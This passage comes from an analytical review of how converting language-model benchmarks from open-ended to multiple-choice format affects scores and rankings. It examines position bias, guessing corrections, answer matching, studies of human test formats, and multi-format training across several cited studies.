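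They tested ten models in both formats and put the correct program in each of the four answer positions. The table shows five of the models, with figures in percent. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Writing the program | Right answer at A | At B | At C | At D | Average | Average, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 40.5 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 14.0 | 0.6 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
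| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 43.2 | 40.9 | 74.4 | 64.0 | 39.0 | 54.6 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 56.1 | 1.2 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 38.2 |
| Phind-CodeLlama-34B | 72.0 | 6.1 | 90.9 | 75.0 | 46.3 | 54.6 | 39.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 40.2 | 22.6 | 74.4 | 72.0 | 63.4 | 58.1 | 44.1 |

Whether conversion made the test easier depends on the position of the right answer. Phind-CodeLlama wrote 72.0% of the programs correctly. When it had to choose the correct program instead, it scored 90.9% with the right answer at B but only 6.1% with it at A. The correction for guessing makes sense only for the average over all positions. Applied to CodeLlama-7B's 90.2% at B alone, it would suggest that the model could answer 87% of the questions without guessing. On the corrected averages, nine of the ten models, all but Mixtral, did worse at choosing programs than at writing them.

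Manh and colleagues take the disagreement between the formats as a sign that HumanEval overestimates how well models understand code, partly because its problems have leaked, but the scores support little of this. A model that almost never chooses A is failing to use the format, however well it understands the programs. Phind-CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder-7B have the same multiple-choice average, although they were 29 points apart at writing code. Leaked problems could explain some of that gap, but position bias could equally be hiding a real difference in ability.

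### Four influences on difficulty

Guessing helps more when there are fewer options. A model that knows 48% of the answers and guesses the rest should score 74% with two options, 61% with four and about 54% with eight. Zhang and colleagues tried every number from two to eight and found a strong correlation with GSM8K each time. With two options, however, a model's accuracy depended heavily on the position of the correct answer, because some models favoured A and others B. The correction for guessing accounts for the number of options but not for these preferences.

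Distractors are also harder when they are close to the right answer, in the sense that a model might reach them by a likely error, even if the numbers are far apart. The random numbers were often nearer to the right answer than the mistakes made by models, one of which was 30,040 for a problem whose answer is 72. Distractors meant to be harder do not always work. Raman and colleagues compared how well models could answer MMLU and MMLU-Pro from the options alone, adjusting for the number of options. Most models did worse on MMLU-Pro, but two Mistral models did better. The conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model chooses often doesn't reflect the mistake it made, so even distractors taken from real errors are a poor guide to what went wrong.

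A multiple-choice format that is much harder than the original for models answering at once can be easier for models that can reason in writing and test each option. Raman and colleagues let 27 models reason step by step, with and without the options in view. They report that models above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options, and that reasoning models gained even more. OpenAI's o3 can't have gained that much, because it already scored 77.3% without options. But guessing alone would have raised its score only to 83.0%, and nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options. Some of the gap may come from the strict grading of open answers. The scores also combine many benchmarks, so they don't show how much easier GSM-MC became. When models without built-in reasoning worked out an answer before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores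 still predicted their open-ended scores well.

The scoring rule can change the result even when the model's answers stay the same. Zhang and colleagues call GSM-MC robust because scores hardly changed across the ten versions of the test. For LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, the standard deviation was 1.37 points. But a model that had a 61% chance on every question, drawn afresh each time, would show almost the same spread:

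$$\sqrt{\frac{0.61\times 0.39}{1319}}\approx 1.34\%$$

Ten versions are too few for a precise estimate, but the set of questions the model got right probably changed considerably from one version to the next. Such changes don't show up in an average, but Lin and colleagues' rule, which requires the right choice in every order, would count many of those questions as failures. Scores also depend on how a program reads the answers. In CodeMMLU, GPT-4o scored lower when it reasoned step by step, which Manh and colleagues attributed to such reasoning being unsuited to knowledge questions. But their program accepted only a bare letter or a phrase like "answer is B" and counted everything else as unanswered, so some of the lost points may have come from correct answers in the wrong format.

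## The same questions in both formats: scores, rankings and abilities

Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.86 between GSM8K and its multiple-choice version, which is close to what educational researchers have found for people. The educational studies go back decades and show why comparing two formats requires matched questions. Studies of language models have started to use matched questions too, but their results conflict on whether models keep their ranking when the answer options are removed.

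### Human test-takers

In 2003, Rodriguez combined the results of 67 studies that compared multiple-choice with written-answer tests. According to Hift (2014), in *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place*, the average correlation was 0.92 in the 21 studies that used the same question text in both formats, and 0.85 in the 35 that did not. These figures include a correction for measurement error, such as lucky guesses and uneven marking, which lowers the correlation between any two tests. The usual correction is

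$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_1R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two tests, meaning how well each would correlate with an equivalent version of itself. Without the correction, Rodriguez's average was 0.67, as Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023) note in *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*. If the reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.7, for example, an observed correlation of 0.67 would become 0.90.

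Scores on the two formats correlate more closely when the questions have identical wording, because only the options differ. If the wording also differs, one test may happen to cover topics that a student knows better, which lowers the correlation even if the format makes no difference.

Breuer and colleagues combined 102 studies and found that people scored higher when given answer options, by 0.65 standard deviations on average. The gap was 0.52 when the two formats used identical wording and 0.88 when the wording differed. The exact size is uncertain because the results showed signs of publication bias, and because an earlier analysis of reading and listening tests found an especially large gap with identical wording.

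The effect of format also depends on the subject being tested. In *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977), 199 eighth-grade pupils answered the same items in different formats. The format affected what the items measured in verbal comprehension but not in mathematical reasoning. *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice* (2022) concludes that format does not affect the measurement of factual knowledge either. Hift even suggests that medical schools consider dropping written-answer questions from their final exams.

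These results support conversion only if models take tests as people do. A student can usually do a calculation on paper before choosing an option, but the models tested on GSM-MC could not. A model may also answer "A" to every question or have memorised the test, both of which are rare among students.

### Answer matching

Multiple choice became popular partly because free answers are hard to grade. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) propose using a second model to grade them. The tested model answers the question without seeing any options. The grading model then gets the question, this answer and a reference answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. If the reference is "light-year", it should accept "you would measure it in light-years".

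In answer matching, the grading model doesn't need to be able to solve the question, because it has a reference answer. In the more common use of a language model as a judge, the model has no reference answer and must work out whether the response is right.

Chandak and colleagues compared several methods on the hardest MATH problems, where a program can check free answers by algebra. They measured agreement with that program by Scott's π:

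$$\pi=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they mark answers as correct. The tested model was Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Comparing the probabilities of the options' text, without showing the list | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
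| Free answer, judged by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| Free answer, matched to the reference by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Free answer, matched to the reference by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

A small model with the reference answer graded far better than a model about 400 times its size without it. Two methods can also give similar average scores while disagreeing on many individual problems. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% with separate true-or-false judgments and 52% with answer matching, but a π of 0.43 at these scores means that the two methods disagreed on about 28% of the problems.

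Mathematical answers are easy to grade because programs can already compare formulas. For answers in ordinary language, two of the researchers graded about 800 model responses each on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They kept only questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. Recent grading models, including the small Qwen3-4B, agreed with a human grader nearly as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Agreement was lower for models that judged responses without a reference answer, and lowest for multiple choice.

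This comparison somewhat favours answer matching, because the human graders also compared each response with the reference. If the reference was wrong, the humans and the grading model would make the same mistake. The result shows that models can now reliably check a response against a reference, which Chandak and colleagues say earlier models could not do.

Rankings changed when Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models in both formats. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings when the models had to write their answers. R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. The researchers suggest that the commercial models rose because their developers had optimised them for chat. Some of the smaller changes are probably due to chance, because a score of 60% on 126 questions has a standard error of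 4.4 points, but the researchers marked some changes as statistically significant.

Scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points when the answer options were removed, and the best model got about 60%. So the test was still hard, even though it looked nearly solved as multiple choice. Free answers didn't cost more to evaluate, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider, and the extra text cost more than grading the free answers.

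Answer matching makes open-ended tests easier to grade, which removes one reason for converting them to multiple choice. It doesn't solve the problem of leaks, because a model that has memorised the reference answer can still write it down and get full credit. Answer matching also doesn't suit tasks with many different right answers. For code, Chandak and colleagues recommend running the program instead.

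### Recognising, eliminating and producing an answer

A student can answer "What is 17 × 24?", with the options 381, 408, 425 and 618, in several ways. One is to do the multiplication, which would work equally well without the options. Another is to recognise 408, either by remembering it from an earlier test or by checking that 408 divided by 24 is 17. The student can also eliminate the wrong options. The last digit must be 8, because 7 × 4 is 28, and the product must be below 500, because 20 × 25 is 500. Only 408 meets both conditions, so the student can choose it without working out 17 × 24.

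An open-ended test requires a model to produce the answer, while a multiple-choice test also lets it recognize the right option or eliminate the wrong ones. Leaked test data helps a model recognize the right option even if it can't reproduce the answer unprompted. A model can also reach the right option by elimination without having seen leaked data or knowing the answer, and sometimes without seeing the question, as the options-only tests showed.

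Chandak and colleagues explain that a model that could always tell whether a single proposed answer is right could also answer every multiple-choice question, by checking the options one at a time. The reverse is not true, because a model can answer multiple-choice questions by elimination, which relies on one of the options being right. They add that producing a right answer is usually harder than recognizing one if there is only one, but can be easier if there are many. For example, a model can write a working program using a method it knows well, but to judge someone else's program it may have to follow an unfamiliar one.

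In tests of Qwen models of different sizes, choosing among options was much easier than judging each option separately or writing an answer. Judging and writing were about equally hard for the larger models, but the smaller models were worse at judging than at writing. This is further evidence against the assumption in CodeReviewQA that a model which can write a revision should be able to recognise it.

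Raman and colleagues tried to separate production from the use of options by changing when a model sees them. In one condition, the model got the question and options together and then reasoned. In another, it reasoned and answered without options, then saw them and had to reply with a single letter. They defined exploitation as the score with options minus what the model would get if it solved the same questions as without options and guessed the rest:

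$$E=A_{\text{options}}-\left(A_{\text{free}}+\frac{1-A_{\text{free}}}{k}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of options. A model that scores 60% without options should get 70% with four options. If it gets 90%, $E$ is 20 points.

A positive $E$ is only partly due to the harmless case in which a model makes a small error, finds that its result is not among the options and picks the nearest one. This accounted for about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Raman and colleagues also subtracted the score each model could get from the options alone, and gave it credit if either its free answer or the letter it chose afterwards was correct. All but one of the models they could test this way still did better when they saw the options before reasoning. The models were therefore using the question and options together, for instance by substituting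 each option into an equation.

Reasoning models complicate this design because most of them can't answer with a single letter without reasoning again, which gives them a second chance to use the options. Only the Qwen3 models allowed reasoning to be turned off. For the others, Raman and colleagues replaced one option with "No other option is correct", which was the right answer in one question out of $k$. When models had already reasoned without options, this change lowered most scores by 2 to 15 points.

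When the new option was correct, a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 chose it in 58% of cases and picked a wrong answer in the other 42%. It seldom chose the new option by mistake. When an ordinary option was correct, it chose one of the ordinary options in 94% of cases. The 42% probably includes many questions that the model could not have solved in any format. Even so, an evaluator who used only ordinary options would not have noticed how often the model chose the most plausible of several wrong answers.

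Options can also lower scores. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models scored substantially higher on HiToM, a test about what characters in a story believe, when the options were removed. With options, the models often stopped following the story step by step and looked for reasons to justify one option or another. Qwen3-8B without reasoning, however, fell from 55.7% to 51.0% when the options were removed. Even without options, the models could find the possible answers in the story, whereas mathematics questions usually don't contain them.

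### Three studies from 2026 and one from 2025

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, is the news study in which six models kept their ranking without options. The chatbots could search the web. Across 850 pairs of answers, removing the five options lowered the average score from 86.9% to 70.2–71.1%, depending on the grader. Random guessing on the questions they missed without options would have raised the lower score only to about 76%, so the options also helped in other ways. The weakest model, GPT-4o mini, lost 22 points without them, while Grok 4 lost 13 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11.

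The 850 pairs come from only 150 questions, so they are not independent tests of the format. Grading error is unlikely to explain the gap. Three language models graded every free answer, and all three agreed on 805 of the 850. Even if all 45 disputed answers had been right but marked wrong, the score would have risen by about 5 points, a third of the difference. The graders could still have made the same mistakes, but most of the answers were names, dates or figures, which are easy to compare.

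Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, found much less consistency. They gave seven AI systems real medical cases that experts had chosen because they expected the systems to be misled. Nearly all the cases included X-rays or other images. Six cases appeared in both formats, which gave 42 pairs of verdicts. The two verdicts differed in 16 of those pairs.

| Case | Passed with options | Passed without options | Passed only with options | Passed only without options |
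|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerative disease of the neck | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Pelvic injury | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Failed knee fixation | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Hip fracture with other illness | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Multiple leg injuries | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Deformity in both legs of a child | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 of 42 | 12 of 42 | 6 | 10 |

Overall, the systems did slightly better without options, but only because of the neck case. If that case is excluded, they passed 7 of 35 with options and 5 of 35 without.

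Chatbots vary from one run to the next, so some verdicts would change even if a system answered the same question twice in the same format. In Hou and colleagues' test, two runs of one model differed on about 19% of mathematics questions. Sharma and colleagues did not measure this rate in their experiment, and the 38% should be compared with it. They say that the effect of the format is real because the confidence interval for the share of changed verdicts, 25–53%, excludes zero, but run-to-run variation alone could produce a share above zero. The interval also treats the 42 pairs as independent, although there were only six patients and the systems tended to fail together.

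The two formats were also graded differently. Without options, a system passed if its answer would have been acceptable care, whereas with options it had to choose the right one and also read the images and reason correctly, so a lucky guess did not count. Some of the wrong options were answers that systems had given without options, which would make them unusually likely to be chosen. ClinEdge is therefore good evidence that options do not always make a question easier, but weak evidence about how often they change a result.

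*LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger sample. Twelve models answered 1,080 questions, in both formats, about recordings from 10 minutes to more than two hours long. Language models graded the open answers from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria for each question. Success on the multiple-choice version only weakly predicted these grades, with an AUC of 0.65.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right with options has a higher open-answer grade than a randomly chosen question it got wrong:

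$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_1n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}\left[I(s_i>s_j)+\tfrac12 I(s_i=s_j)\right]$$

where $s_i$ are the grades of the $n_1$ questions answered correctly with options, $s_j$ are those of the $n_0$ others, and $I$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if not. Suppose that a model got three questions right with options, and that its open answers to them earned 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Its open answers to two questions it got wrong earned 0.5 and 0.3. Of the six possible pairs, the question it got right has the higher grade in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 would mean no relationship, and 1 a perfect one.

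Lucky guesses lower the AUC, but probably not to 0.65 by themselves. If a model scored 60% with four options and guessed whenever it did not know, about 22% of its right answers would be lucky guesses. If its open answers perfectly separated the questions it knew from the rest, the AUC would be 0.89, or 0.75 for a model that scored 40%.

Grading probably explains part of the remaining difference. The direct answer has a weight of 1, and each supporting detail has a weight of 0.5 and may also need the right time in the recording. On a question with one direct answer and two supporting details, a model that gives only the direct answer gets 1 out of 2, or 0.5, and so does a model that gets only the details right. In the multiple-choice format, the first model would probably be right and the second wrong. The open format therefore measures completeness and timing as well as the answer, and errors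 by the grading models would weaken the relationship further. With 1,080 questions, chance is a much smaller concern than in ClinEdge.

Multiple-choice rankings can be unstable even when the questions keep their options. An earlier study of questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models on five benchmarks in 48 layouts that differed only in the option labels, such as "A" or "1", and the punctuation around them. On one benchmark, LLaVA-OV moved from second-lowest to first place between two layouts, with a difference of nearly 50 points. The researchers rotated the options, so a preference for certain positions does not explain this. One cause was that some models' tokenizers merged a bracket and a letter into a single token, so the answer letter never appeared on its own in the prompt.

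Larger models were not consistently more stable. On a test of finding details in images, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored between 78.9% and 81.5%, and the 7B version between 72.7% and 81.7%. The smaller model beat the larger one in 7 of the 48 layouts. Gemma-3-27B varied by 5.9 points, more than the 4B version's 3.9. GPT-5.2-mini and GPT-5.2-nano each varied by about 4 points, though mini scored higher in every layout.

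Rosenthal and colleagues also found that multiple choice substantially overestimated how well the models could answer without options, and that the two formats' rankings correlated only weakly. They take this as evidence that multiple choice partly measures skill at selecting options. The instability is another possible reason for the weak correlation. As in human testing, a ranking that changes with the punctuation has low reliability, which limits how closely it can match any other ranking.

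### When conversion preserves a ranking

These results are easier to compare if the effect of adding options is split into gains and losses. Let $F$ be a model's score without options, $g$ the share of its failures that options turn into successes, and $\ell$ the share of its successes that they turn into failures. Its multiple-choice score is

$$M=(1-\ell)F+g(1-F)$$

If two models A and B have the same $g$ and $\ell$, then

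$$M_A-M_B=(1-\ell-g)(F_A-F_B)$$

and they keep their order as long as $g+\ell$ is below 1. The difference between them shrinks, however. In the news study, the average score rose from about 70.6% to 86.9%. If there were no losses, options turned 55% of the failures into successes, and a 10-point difference between two chatbots would shrink to 4.5 points. This fits the finding that the weakest model lost the most when the options disappeared. A converted test may therefore need more questions to separate two models, even if it ranks them correctly.

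Adding options can change the models' ranking if some models benefit more than others. Suppose that model A scores 70% without options and model B scores 65%, and that both still get those questions right when options are added. If A now also answers 40% of the questions it had missed correctly, and B 60%, A's score rises to 82% and B's to 86%. B might be better at eliminating wrong options or have had more practice with multiple choice. It might also have trained on the original test and recognise the old answers, in which case the conversion would have put the contaminated model ahead.

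In ClinEdge, the two formats hardly seemed to measure the same thing. Of the 12 cases that systems passed without answer options, they passed 2 (17%) with options. Of the 30 they failed without options, they passed 6 (20%) with them. Leaving out the neck case makes both figures 20%. The numbers are tiny, but success in one format did not tend to go with success in the other.

A ranking is most likely to stay the same in both formats when the gaps between models are large, the models are about equally used to multiple choice, and each question has one short answer that graders can check. The news questions largely fit this description. For a treatment plan, a model answering in the open format must decide what the plan should contain, while in multiple choice it only has to compare complete plans. Similarly, to write a revision in a code review, a model must find the right lines and decide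 how to change them.

Even if models rank the same in both formats, that doesn't prove the formats test the same ability. General ability affects scores on most tests, so strong models may come first both at writing repairs and at choosing them.

### Training on several formats

Some of the difference between formats comes from the models and can be reduced by training. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) took 11,842 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and rewrote each as a true-or-false, a fill-in-the-blank and an open-ended question. Each format, including the original multiple choice, had three wordings, and a format counted as solved if the model answered at least two of them correctly. All versions of a question stayed in the same data split, so no test question appeared in training in another form.

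Before training, GLM4-9B solved 12.08% of the questions in all four formats. Training on all the formats raised this to 19.61%. A similar amount of training on multiple-choice questions alone mainly improved multiple-choice scores and left consistency across formats largely unchanged, so the variety of formats mattered more than the amount of training. Rewriting about 30% of the training questions often produced most of the gain, especially when Liu and colleagues chose questions on which the model's results had differed most between formats.

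They measure robustness as

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{\text{share solved in all four formats}}{\text{share solved in at least one format}}$$

For GLM4-9B, consistency across formats rose by 35%, while the share of questions solved in all four formats rose by 62%. The share solved in at least one format must therefore have risen by about 20%, so the model also learned to solve more questions.

Guessing distorts this measure. A model that could only guess true-or-false and four-option answers, each independently, would still solve about 58% of the questions in at least one format, but almost none in all four. Low robustness can therefore reflect lucky guesses as well as knowledge that a model fails to use in another format. Faulty rewriting may also contribute, since human checkers found that about 8% of a sample of rewrites did not preserve the intended answer.

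Training narrowed the gap, but GLM4-9B still failed about 80% of the questions in at least one format. For contaminated benchmarks, such training could even be a disadvantage, because the earlier experiment with facts about countries suggests that practice with a new format also helps a model retrieve what it has memorised. Liu and colleagues did not leak any test questions, so they did not test this directly.
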